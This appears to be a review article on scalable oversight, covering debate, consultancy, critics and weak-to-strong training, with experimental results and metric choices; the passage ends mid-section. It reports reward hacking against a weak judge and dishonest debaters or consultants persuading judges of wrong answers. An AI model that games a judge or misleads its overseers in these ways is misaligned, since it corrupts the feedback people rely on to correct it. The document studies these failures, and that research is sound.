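# Which task properties predict whether scalable oversight methods will help

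## What the methods are and how their help is measured

Scalable oversight is a family of methods by which a weaker supervisor, human or machine, gives accurate feedback to a more capable AI system. Developers need such methods because they train language models on ratings of the models' answers, and the rater has to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more frequent. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model does the rating. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, where no human reviewer could reliably determine whether the code is safe to run or does what the user wanted. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael,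 2024) has a more everyday example, a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, which nobody can usefully correct without understanding the science.

A rater's mistakes also do disproportionate damage in training, because training favours whatever earns reward, and an answer that exploits a systematic mistake earns as much as a correct one. Exploiting mistakes in this way is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge, and the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

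### The methods

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced debate in *AI safety via debate*. They ranked tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. Other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are ones a person cannot perform but can still judge. Harder still are tasks where even a fully explained answer may hide a flaw too subtle for the person to find, so another system must point it out, and that criticism may itself be flawed. They proposed debate for such tasks, as a game in which two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and names the winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which they treated as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

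A short debate can settle a large question because it follows only one line of argument, the one that the two sides consider decisive. A novice cannot assess a move by a superhuman Go program, but if a copy of the program replies and the two play to the end, the novice can count the score. Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical example, in which Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some huge number. If her total is wrong, her count for the lower or the upper half of the range must also be wrong. Bob names the wrong half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can test. In complexity theory, a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, to feasible computations) can check any answer in the class NP when one agent supplies the evidence. When two agents debate optimally, the judge can check answers in PSPACE,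 the much larger class of problems solvable with a feasible amount of memory. This is an analogy, and the paper's one experiment was modest. Agents revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, whose accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Researchers testing debate with language models changed the rules somewhat. They usually start with a question that has two candidate answers, one of them correct, and assign one answer to each debater. The debaters see the question and each other's earlier arguments. After a set number of rounds, the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. In some experiments the debaters also have a text, and the judge sees only the passages they quote from it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added "open" debate, in which one debater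 argues for the answer it would choose itself and the opponent argues for the other.

Consultancy is debate without the opponent. One AI, the consultant, argues for one answer to a judge, who may ask questions and then decides. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In their version, assigned consultancy, a coin flip determines which answer the consultant must defend. They meant it to represent a worst case of RLHF, where a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Roger (2024) proposed this as the better baseline in *Open consultancy*.

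A critic reads another model's answer and reports any errors it finds to the judge, rather than arguing for an answer of its own. The judge sees the question, the answer and the critique, and rules on whether the answer is correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) built a form of debate around such a critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A "proposer" produces a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, both may add speeches, and the judge sees the whole exchange. The critic works more like a checker than an advocate because it is free to agree.

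Weak-to-strong training changes what a stronger model learns from the judge's labels without changing the labels themselves. Burns and colleagues fine-tune a small model on true answers and have it label new examples. They then train a large model on those labels, including the incorrect ones. The small model never sees the large model's work, and the large model decides alone at test time. The hope is that the large model has already learned most of what the task requires during pretraining, so even poor labels are enough to bring out that knowledge.

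### Compared with what?

To test whether these methods help, a researcher needs questions whose answers the researcher knows but the judge doesn't. In the usual design, called "sandwiching", a supervisor who is weaker than an expert uses the AI and the oversight method, and the researcher measures how close the supervisor gets to expert performance. How much the method appears to help depends on what the result is compared with, and the literature uses at least four points of comparison.

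The judge-alone baseline is the judge's accuracy with no debater, consultant or critic. It takes two forms that are easy to confuse. In one, the judge picks between two answers to a question. In the other, the judge reads a question and a model's solution and decides whether the solution is correct, which is a different ability from solving the problem unaided. At the other extreme, the judge sees all the evidence, such as the full text the debaters quote from. If a method gives lower accuracy than this, handing over the text would have been better than arguing about it, provided the judge could read it all.

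The two consultancies fall between these. The same result can look good or bad depending on which of the four it is compared with. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a hidden-text experiment in which a model judge scored 48% alone, 54% with assigned consultancy, 76% with debate and about 92% when it could read the text.

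Assigned and open consultancy give different scores to a judge who always agrees with the consultant. In assigned consultancy, this judge is right half of the time if the experimenter assigns the wrong answer half of the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses the answer, so the judge is right as often as the consultant. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, consultants who chose their answer were right on 88% of questions about hidden texts, 84% of questions with no hidden text and 71% of questions with images. A judge who always agreed would have had the same scores without supervising anything.

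A little algebra shows how far this goes. Let the judge accept a right consultant with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*, and let the consultant, when free to choose, be right with probability *q*. Then

$$\text{assigned accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b), \qquad \text{open accuracy} = q\,a + (1-q)(1-b).$$

For example, a judge might catch half of the consultant's errors (*b* = 0.5) and accept 90% of its right answers (*a* = 0.9). Under assignment, this judge scores 70%, compared with 50% for a judge who always agrees. With a free consultant who is right 88% of the time, the same judge scores 85.2%, which is worse than the 88% it would get by always agreeing. The example assumes that *a* and *b* are the same in both settings, but they may differ. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were worse at catching a wrong consultant when it had chosen its answer freely,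 perhaps because the questions that fool a strong model are harder than average.

Researchers disagree about which baseline to use. Kenton and colleagues themselves call assigned consultancy a weak one, since half of the advice is wrong by design, so beating it proves little. Roger goes further, arguing that if the true side of a question is more convincing, a consultant trained only to convince will choose that side even if it has bad intentions, and after training one can just take its answer. One critic replied that the true side isn't guaranteed to be more convincing. A lay judge who hears only one side may accept a plausible proof that √3 is rational as readily as a proof that it is irrational. In debate, the clash between the two exposes the bad proof. A researcher on the original consultancy experiments also replied, defending the coin flip that assigns the consultant's side as a way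 to measure what oversight adds. If a model is known to be 90% accurate, a judge can defer to it and score 90% without supervising at all, which makes it hard to see how much information the oversight method itself contributes.

Both sides have a point because they are asking different questions. Someone who wants the best answer today should compare debate with open consultancy, or with simply trusting the strong model. Someone who wants a training signal needs to know how often the judge rewards a wrong answer, and overall accuracy in open consultancy barely shows this. In the forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the experimenters said they scored the judge's verdicts rather than the consultant's answers because of the training signal.

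### Accuracy, macro-F1 and the recovered gap

Accuracy is the number of right verdicts divided by the number of verdicts. It serves well when half of the answers are correct and badly when most are, since a judge can then do well by approving everything. For this reason Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1. For each class *c*, "correct" or "incorrect", count the answers that the judge rightly puts in the class (TP), those that the judge wrongly puts there (FP) and those that belong there but that the judge misses (FN). Then

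$$F_1(c) = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1(\text{correct}) + F_1(\text{incorrect})}{2}.$$

The discussion in the companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), uses the example of a judge who always says "correct" when 60.8% of the answers are correct. Out of 1,000 answers, this judge approves 608 rightly and 392 wrongly, for an accuracy of 0.608. F1 is 1,216/1,608, or 0.756, for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", since the judge never gives that verdict. Macro-F1, the average of the two, is therefore 0.378.

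Macro-F1 has its own bias towards judges who divide their verdicts evenly, as a commenter on the post objected. When half of the answers are correct, a judge who tosses a coin gets 0.5, and one who says "correct" at random nine times in ten gets about 0.405, though neither has any information. The team agreed and recalculated the results with Youden's *J*, the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the main gains remained. In the notation above, *J* is *a* − *b*, which is zero for anyone who guesses. Accuracy in assigned consultancy equals ½ + *J*/2, so the coin flip in that baseline corrects for the same bias.

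For weak-to-strong training, Burns and colleagues define the performance gap recovered (PGR) using three scores: the weak supervisor's score, the strong model's score after training on the supervisor's labels, and the strong model's score after training on true labels, which they call the ceiling.

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Other researchers have used the formula with different end points, so interpreting a score requires knowing which gap is in the denominator. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues used training against an unaided judge as the bottom (peak accuracy 0.7263) and training on true answers as the top (0.7730). Training with debate reached 0.7474,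 a gain of 2.1 percentage points, which is about 45% of the 4.7-point gap.

### What might predict success

Researchers have offered a number of explanations for why a method helps in one place and fails in another. Seven of them recur.

| Candidate predictor | What it means | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden evidence | The debaters can see decisive material that the judge cannot | The task as the experimenter sets it up |
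| Checkability of the answer | A test, a calculation or a known result can settle whether the answer is right | The task |
| Generation-verification gap | A model checks answers better than it produces them | The task and one model |
| Critic-judge gap | The critic tells right answers from wrong ones better than the unaided judge | The task and two models |
| Capability gap | The overseen model has more knowledge or skill than the judge | The two models, on that task |
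| Checkable steps | The argument splits into pieces that the judge can verify one at a time | The task and the judge |
| Prior beliefs | The judge already leans towards an answer | The judge and the topic |

Only the top two rows describe the task more or less by itself. The generation-verification gap also depends on the model, because it is a particular model's accuracy in checking answers minus its accuracy in solving the problems. This gap is the traditional reason for optimism. Khan and colleagues say that using weaker models to align stronger ones rests on the fundamental assumption that recognising or criticising an answer is easier than producing it. The critic-judge gap is the critic's macro-F1 minus that of a judge who sees only the answer. A critic may be far better at checking than at solving and still not help a judge who checks just as well.

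Elasky and colleagues' rerun of their programming experiment shows how much depends on the pairing. They kept the same problems, solutions, critiques and speeches, and replaced only the judge with a larger model from the same family. Debate's advantage over open consultancy fell from 0.140 to 0.033 in macro-F1. Debate's score barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837, but the stronger judge needed less help, and consultancy's score rose from 0.692 to 0.805.

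## Debate about evidence the judge cannot see

The simplest way to make a judge need help is to hide the evidence from it. Most of the experiments that found a benefit from debate did this by hiding the texts in QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They mainly use its science-fiction stories, which are about 5,000 words long. Because the stories are invented and mostly obscure, a judge can rarely answer from general knowledge. Researchers choose questions that people usually get wrong after 45 seconds with the story but get right with unlimited time. From each question's four options, the debate researchers keep the right answer and the wrong answer that readers found most tempting. Michael describes the design as a stand-in for real expertise, in which someone who has read the story plays the expert and someone who hasn't plays the supervisor.

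### Two null results

The first attempts at this kind of debate failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers read the stories and argued for answers that the researchers assigned. Each argument could have at most 500 characters, backed by one to three short snippets from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers, which are harder to defend.

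The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look through the whole story. Some had only the story, some also had the snippets, and some had the snippets and the arguments. Depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer, accuracy was 62.5–70.2% with the story alone, 72.3–74.0% with snippets and 67.7–71.7% with snippets and arguments. The conditions ranked in nearly the same order in each group of questions. Within each group, the snippets raised accuracy by 3.8–9.8 percentage points, and adding the arguments then lowered it by 1.6–4.6. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers reported ignoring the arguments, some after finding them misleading.

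Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate needed rebuttals, since the writers in their earlier experiment had not seen the other side's arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having ten writers produce counter-arguments to the original arguments. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. After both rounds of argument, they were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who had the story and snippets but no arguments. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage abstention, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

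Poor writing doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and 85–90% of the counter-arguments in the sample clearly answered their intended targets. The questions may have contributed. Some asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and several raters thought both answers to these were defensible.

### Hiding the story altogether

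Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. The judge saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they chose to quote. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the judge's screen highlighted genuine quotations in yellow.

Khan and colleagues describe such a check for debaters that are language models. The debater puts tags around anything it presents as a quotation. A program then searches the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels the quotation as verified if it finds a match and as unverified if it doesn't. The judge has instructions to trust only verified quotations.

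This gives the judge something certain in an exchange where one side is defending a falsehood. But a verified quotation proves only that certain words occur in the story, not that they mean what the debater claims or that no other passage contradicts them. In one of the stories that Parrish and colleagues used, an alien ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed. The wrong answer adds that it will deliver them to bounty hunters, and its defender supports this with a real line in which the ship worries about displeasing its masters. The story contains no bounty hunters, but no quotation can show that. The judge needs someone who has read the story and has a reason to point this out. A debate includes an opponent with that reason, whereas a consultant defending the wrong answer benefits from keeping quiet.

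For their experiment, Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, who served as both debaters and judges. They collected 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people, plus 87 debates and 76 consultancies in which GPT-4 did the arguing. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. A scoring rule discouraged long sessions:

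$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gives to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with 50% on each answer scores −1.

Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% of the time with human consultants (*p* = 0.04). The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would reach only about 92.5%, because some of the questions were faulty or arguable. Human debate was the only condition in which the average score, −0.89, was better than the −1 a judge would get by stopping immediately. On average, the debates revealed only 3.5% of the story.

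Debate had no such advantage in the GPT-4 sessions, where judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, which left debate little room to help. The comparison between debate and consultancy is somewhat loosely controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy four months into data collection and the group of participants changed over time.

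Khan and colleagues then obtained a clear advantage for debate with model debaters, partly by making the debaters more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the one most likely to convince the judge. Debates ran for three rounds, and word limits kept debates and consultancies to the same total length. Debate helped human judges as well as the model judge. On 47 questions, 21 people scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw no transcript scored 60%, though on a different batch of 24 questions.

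Khan and colleagues also varied the debaters' skill. In a tournament of 20 versions, the debaters that won more often also led the judge to the right answer more often when they debated copies of themselves. More persuasive consultants led the judge to the right answer less often. Michael later pointed out that this second result is weaker because the model judge sided with the consultant around 90% of the time, which made it unusually easy to exploit.

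Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, dealt with this problem by first training the judge. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from the two earlier projects until its stated confidence roughly matched its accuracy. They then trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates against itself. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each. The reward was the judge's final confidence in that side, regardless of whether the side was correct, and training made the model more likely to give the speech that led to the higher reward.

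On 433 questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the same model before this training. Training consultants in the same way produced no detectable improvement. After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story and the consultants quoted about 70% fewer, though the consultants' change varied a lot between sessions. The debaters' success also carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o. Their win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

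### What separated the failures from the successes

| Study | Judge's access to the story | Exchange | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | One argument per side | 67.7–71.7% | 72.3–74.0% with snippets only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to 5 minutes | Argument and counter-argument | 72.2% | 74.8% with snippets only |
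| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | 2.7 rounds on average, with questions | 84% | 74% with assigned consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations only | Three rounds | 88% | 78% with assigned consultancy |
| Arnesen and colleagues, all training stages | Quotations only | Two rounds | 77% | 68% with assigned consultancy |

Michael and colleagues offered three explanations for why debate helped their judges when it had not helped those of Parrish and colleagues. Their debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, and the judge could ask questions but could not read the story. Later results weaken the first two explanations. Khan and colleagues found that human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read a finished transcript, and that model judges did best after one or two rounds. Arnesen and colleagues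 also found that judges were as accurate after one round as after two.

The GPT-4 sessions showed that debater skill affects how much debate outperforms consultancy. It is less clear that skill explains the early failures, because the researchers rated the writing highly.

The remaining explanation is the judge's access to the story, but the baseline changed too. In the two null results, judges who saw no arguments still had the story and passages chosen by someone who had read it, which is a strong baseline. The later studies compared debate with a consultant who was wrong half of the time, or with a judge who had nothing. The easier comparison may therefore explain a good part of the reversal.

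Hiding the story can't fully explain these results. Judges who never saw it reached 84% and 88% accuracy, while those who could search it for several minutes reached about 72%. Michael and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly because they selected their questions differently. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. Clearer questions and more committed judges probably explain some of the difference.

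### Retrieval or verification?

In the original theory of debate, the judge succeeds because each side exposes the other's errors. The QuALITY results allow a more modest explanation, in which two people with opposite motives search a long text for passages that favour their own answer, and the judge compares what they find. If so, debate would be a good way to find evidence for a judge who lacks it, but would do much less for a judge who has all the evidence and cannot follow it.

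Arnesen and colleagues provide the most direct support for this reading, because they broke the difference between consultancy and debate into stages. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge's accuracy was as follows:

| Format | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side, which is wrong half of the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side in a separate session, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
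| Double consultancy | Both sides together, neither having seen the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, each able to reply | 77% |

Seven of the nine points appear before the debaters respond to each other. The other two may not come from refutation either, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not. That training may also have improved the opening speeches, since a debater's unsupported claims look weak beside an opponent's quotations.

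In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the model judge was most accurate when it saw quotations alone, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Arguments seem to help the debater who is wrong, who can use them to explain away unfavorable passages. Of the 16 human judges who completed a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. This agrees with the first null result, where snippets raised accuracy and arguments did not. Khan and colleagues also found that debate rarely helped when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Later experiments on a wider range of tasks confirmed that debate helps more when the judge lacks information the debaters have.

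If debate helps by retrieving evidence, the benefit must depend on which passages reach the judge, not only on how much text does. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the human consultants quoted more new material per round than the two debaters combined (402 characters against 362) and revealed more of the story overall (5.8% against 3.5%), yet the consultants' judges did worse. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. An opponent makes such omissions harder, so even on this account the contest between the sides matters.

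Michael and colleagues suggest a further mechanism, closer to the original theory. If an opponent has every reason to refute a claim and doesn't, the judge can give the claim more weight even without a quotation. This might explain how their judges managed with less evidence, but the experiment never tested skilled human debaters without letting them reply, so it can't separate this effect from better selection of evidence. Arnesen and colleagues also caution that their debaters may have been poor at refutation, or that the judge may have ignored good refutations. The case for retrieval is therefore strong for the model debates and unsettled for the human ones.

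If retrieval is the main mechanism, hidden evidence should predict success mainly where a few short passages can settle the question. Khan and colleagues' analysis of the debates that human judges got wrong is consistent with this. In 67% of them the honest debater had chosen quotations poorly, and in 26% the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations at all. Michael and colleagues raise the harder case of knowledge that rests on very many examples, such as an expert's intuition, where no short extract would be enough.

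### Letting the judge check the facts

With quotation checking, the debaters choose what gets checked. In an experiment from April 2026, the judge chose instead. A language model wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Answering the questions required combining several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a trading power. The blockade had cut off the power's supply of tin but had also pushed it into making iron.

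Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question for three rounds, and both could read the description. The judge, which was either the same model or a related one with 8 billion parameters, could not. It could ask an "oracle" whether the description supported a particular claim from the debate. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model, which had the description and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each condition had 318 debates, except the one with twenty queries, which had 39.

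| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

A little checking made both judges worse. For the 70B judge, two queries raised the dishonest debater's wins from 6 to 30. With twenty queries, the dishonest debater won none of 39 debates, which suggests that thorough checking reverses the effect, but the sample is too small to show that it works better than no checking. If the dishonest debater's true win rate were still 1.9%, it would win none of 39 debates nearly half the time.

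The author read the debates that the judge decided correctly without queries but wrongly with them, and found two main causes. In the first, the judge checked a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention whether anyone had disputed it, so the correct answer was "not addressed", but the oracle answered "no". In the second, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed it, and the judge took this as a reason to believe the dishonest debater.

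Allowing two oracle queries lowered each judge's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Wrong replies from the oracle caused about 60% of the 70B judge's new errors. For the 8B judge, about 80% of new errors came from its choice of what to check and what it inferred from the reply. By a rough calculation, a perfect oracle that removed only the errors caused by wrong replies would still leave a loss of about 3 points for the 70B judge and 6 for the 8B judge. Judges can also draw wrong conclusions from verified quotations, since a quotation can be genuine but irrelevant to the question.

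The 1.9% is surprising because Khan and colleagues expected that, without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. Here the judge had no verified evidence and was still almost always correct. The dishonest model may have been bad at inventing. In the author's sample debate, it conceded the main facts about the blockade and disputed only their importance. The wording of the answers may also have revealed which was right, since in that example only the right answer contains specific figures. The results include no judge-alone baseline, so they cannot show how much of the judge's success came from the debate.

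A 2026 experiment with images removed the arguments from debate and kept only the selection of evidence. It extended the pixel experiment of Irving and colleagues by adding consultancy as a comparison. The judge was a small image classifier that always saw 4 of the 36 cells in a picture, and software agents that could see the whole picture chose the cells. The experiment therefore measured how the choice of evidence affected the judge's accuracy. On handwritten digits, the judge was right 60.6% of the time with four random cells and 99.2% of the time with the four cells that best supported the answer of a classifier trained on whole images.

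Whether debate helped depended on the judge's training. A judge trained only on random cells was easy to mislead with carefully chosen ones. With this judge, the strongest debater's proposed answer was correct more often than the strongest consultant's, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points across six sets of images. The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained judges on the evidence that the agents actually selected and told them which answer the agent was defending. On the digits, proposed answers were then correct 94.4% of the time under consultancy and 94.1% under the best form of debate. The judge still saw only a ninth of each image, but an opponent no longer helped because the judge had learned how agents choose evidence to support their answers.

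## One debate protocol on nine kinds of question

Most of the evidence so far concerns judges who have not read the relevant text. But an AI system more capable than its overseer will probably also know more and reason better, and an overseer can have all the information in a problem and still be unable to solve it. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of debate on both gaps in information and gaps in ability. They used the same debate procedure throughout and sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks.

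### The tasks and the judges

| Group | Task | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY | A question about a long story |
| Hidden text | BoolQ | A yes-or-no question about a Wikipedia article |
| Hidden text | GPQA with explanation | A very hard science question, where the hidden text is an expert's explanation of the answer |
| No hidden text | GPQA | The same kind of science question without the explanation |
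| No hidden text | MMLU | A school or college exam question, from many subjects |
| No hidden text | GSM8KQA | Which of two short programs solves a school arithmetic problem |
| No hidden text | PrOntoQA | Which of two chains of logical reasoning is sound |
| No hidden text | TruthfulQA | A question written to tempt language models into common falsehoods |
| Images | MMMU | A college-level question about a picture that everyone can see |

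In the hidden-text tasks, the debaters quote from the text and a program checks the quotations, as in the experiments of Khan and colleagues. In the other six tasks, the judge and the debaters see the same material, so the debaters' only advantage over the judge is greater ability.

The wrong answers vary in quality. For most multiple-choice tasks, the researchers picked one of the wrong options at random, which can make the judge's choice so easy that debate adds little. For the arithmetic task, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 32 programs per problem, and the researchers ran them to find one that produced the known answer and one that didn't. For PrOntoQA, they took a sound chain of reasoning and negated its statements, changing "is" to "is not".

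Hiding a text also matters more in some tasks than in others. Language models already know much of what BoolQ asks about, and the key passage may not settle the question by itself. In one sample debate about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct, both debaters quoted the same sentence, which says the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. One argued that the two ducts must therefore be distinct, and the other argued that a part of the common bile duct is essentially the same thing.

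Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated each question for three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. They wrote simultaneously, so neither saw the other's speech until the next round. For each speech, the model drafted four versions and chose the one it rated most persuasive. The consultant, also Gemini 1.5 Pro, defended each answer once. The judge could question the consultant between rounds, but not the debaters.

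The researchers used four judges. Gemma 7B was the weakest, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were roughly equal, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the same model as the debaters. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images, so it alone judged the questions with images.

### Results by group and judge

Debate gave higher accuracy than assigned consultancy in all three groups, although the result for images is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues say in their main text that consultancy was significantly worse on images, but in an appendix they report significant differences between debate and consultancy except on the image task. On the hidden-text tasks, every judge, even Gemma 7B, did best when it simply read the full text.

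The comparison with the judge-alone baseline is less favourable to debate:

| Judge | Hidden text | No hidden text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (*p* = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse | No significant difference (*p* = 0.11) |

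The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro help separate the effect of hidden evidence from that of a capability gap. As a judge, it was as capable as the debaters in every group of questions. Debate still raised its accuracy when the debaters had a text that it lacked, and lowered its accuracy when they had nothing extra. This shows that debate can help without a capability gap, but it doesn't prove that hidden evidence made the difference, because the questions also differed between the groups. Debate probably lowered accuracy on the other tasks because a judge that could have worked out the answer by itself gains little from hearing the case for it, and must also resist a capable argument for the wrong answer.

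GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro come closest to the situation that scalable oversight is meant for, since they were weaker than the debaters but could follow them. Their results don't conflict, even though they fall on opposite sides of the usual 5% threshold. A *p*-value of 0.037 is only slightly stronger evidence than one of 0.1, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four judges, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0125. The researchers interpret the results as showing that debate had a small benefit or none.

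The image result is even weaker evidence because it rests on a single task. With 128 questions, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about ±7.5 percentage points. Comparing two methods on the same questions can be more precise, but a modest benefit could still have gone undetected.

A judge can apparently be too weak to benefit from debate, as well as too strong. The researchers suggest that Gemma 7B could not learn much from the arguments, and the length of the transcripts may have been part of the problem. When they added six worked examples to its instructions, it failed to give usable verdicts on debates in three of the tasks, which they suspected was because of the longer input. They proposed both limits after testing only four judges, so the idea needed testing elsewhere. *When does debate help a weak judge* has since reported a similar pattern in newer models on code and logic.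 Debate failed there when the judge merely summarised the critic's reasoning without engaging with it, or could already classify answers as well as the critic.

### Why judges erred with everything in view

The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not act on it. In the twelfth, the honest debater argued badly.

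These failures are evidence about whether debate helps through retrieval or verification. The debaters often exposed the error, as the original theory requires, but the judge failed to check it, so better debaters would not have helped much.

The TruthfulQA errors had other causes. Six of the twelve came from ambiguous questions, where the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited its answer. Even a more skilled judge could not have fully prevented these. In two other debates the honest debater argued poorly, and in two more the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. Of the remaining two errors, one was a logical slip and the other came from a question that could not be settled without outside information.

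Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training is partly responsible. Developers fine-tune language models to answer questions directly and select training methods by how well the models do so, but judging a debate is unfamiliar to them. If the researchers are right, the judge-alone baseline has an unfair advantage, and fine-tuning judges on debates might reverse some of the results. Asking the judges to reason before giving a verdict didn't help, and sometimes lowered their accuracy. The researchers guess that when a weak judge writes out its own reasoning, it then ignores the better reasoning in the transcript.

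The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often a debater's objection saved the judge from a mistake. The judge was also as capable as the debaters, and a weaker judge may fail in different ways.

### The same science questions with and without an explanation

Comparing whole groups of tasks mixes the effect of hidden evidence with the effects of other differences between the tasks, such as whether they involve a science-fiction story or arithmetic. GPQA is the closest the experiment has to a controlled comparison because it appears in both groups. Its questions cover biology, chemistry and physics and are hard to answer even with a search engine. In both versions, a judge working alone sees a question and two answers, so the baseline is essentially the same.

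The hidden-text version gives the debaters an expert's detailed explanation of the correct answer, which they have to work out for themselves in the plain version, and takes nothing away from the judge. The debater defending the right answer has the reason in front of it, whereas in the plain version it may not know why the answer is right. Its opponent has to argue against the expert's explanation. The judge sees quotations from the explanation that a program has verified, and a well-chosen one could come close to giving the answer away.

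So even a large difference between the two versions could come from better-informed debaters, trustworthy quotations, or both. This matters because a developer can often make debaters better informed, but can supply verified quotations only where an authoritative text exists. Adding a version in which the debaters read the explanation but cannot quote it would help separate the two effects. The paper's significance tests pool the tasks within each group, so they don't test the GPQA pair by itself.

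The same problem affects "hidden evidence" as a predictor more generally. In all three hidden-text tasks, the judge couldn't see the source, but the debaters could quote it and a program could check it. The experiment shows that debate helps under those conditions, but doesn't show that it would help if nobody could verify the evidence the judge lacked.

### When the strong model chooses the wrong answer

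In the results above, the experimenters chose which answer each model defended. In training, a model would propose its own answer and be rewarded according to the judge's verdict. Kenton and colleagues therefore also examined open consultancy and open debate, in which a model chooses the answer to defend. In open debate, they call the debater who defends that choice the protagonist.

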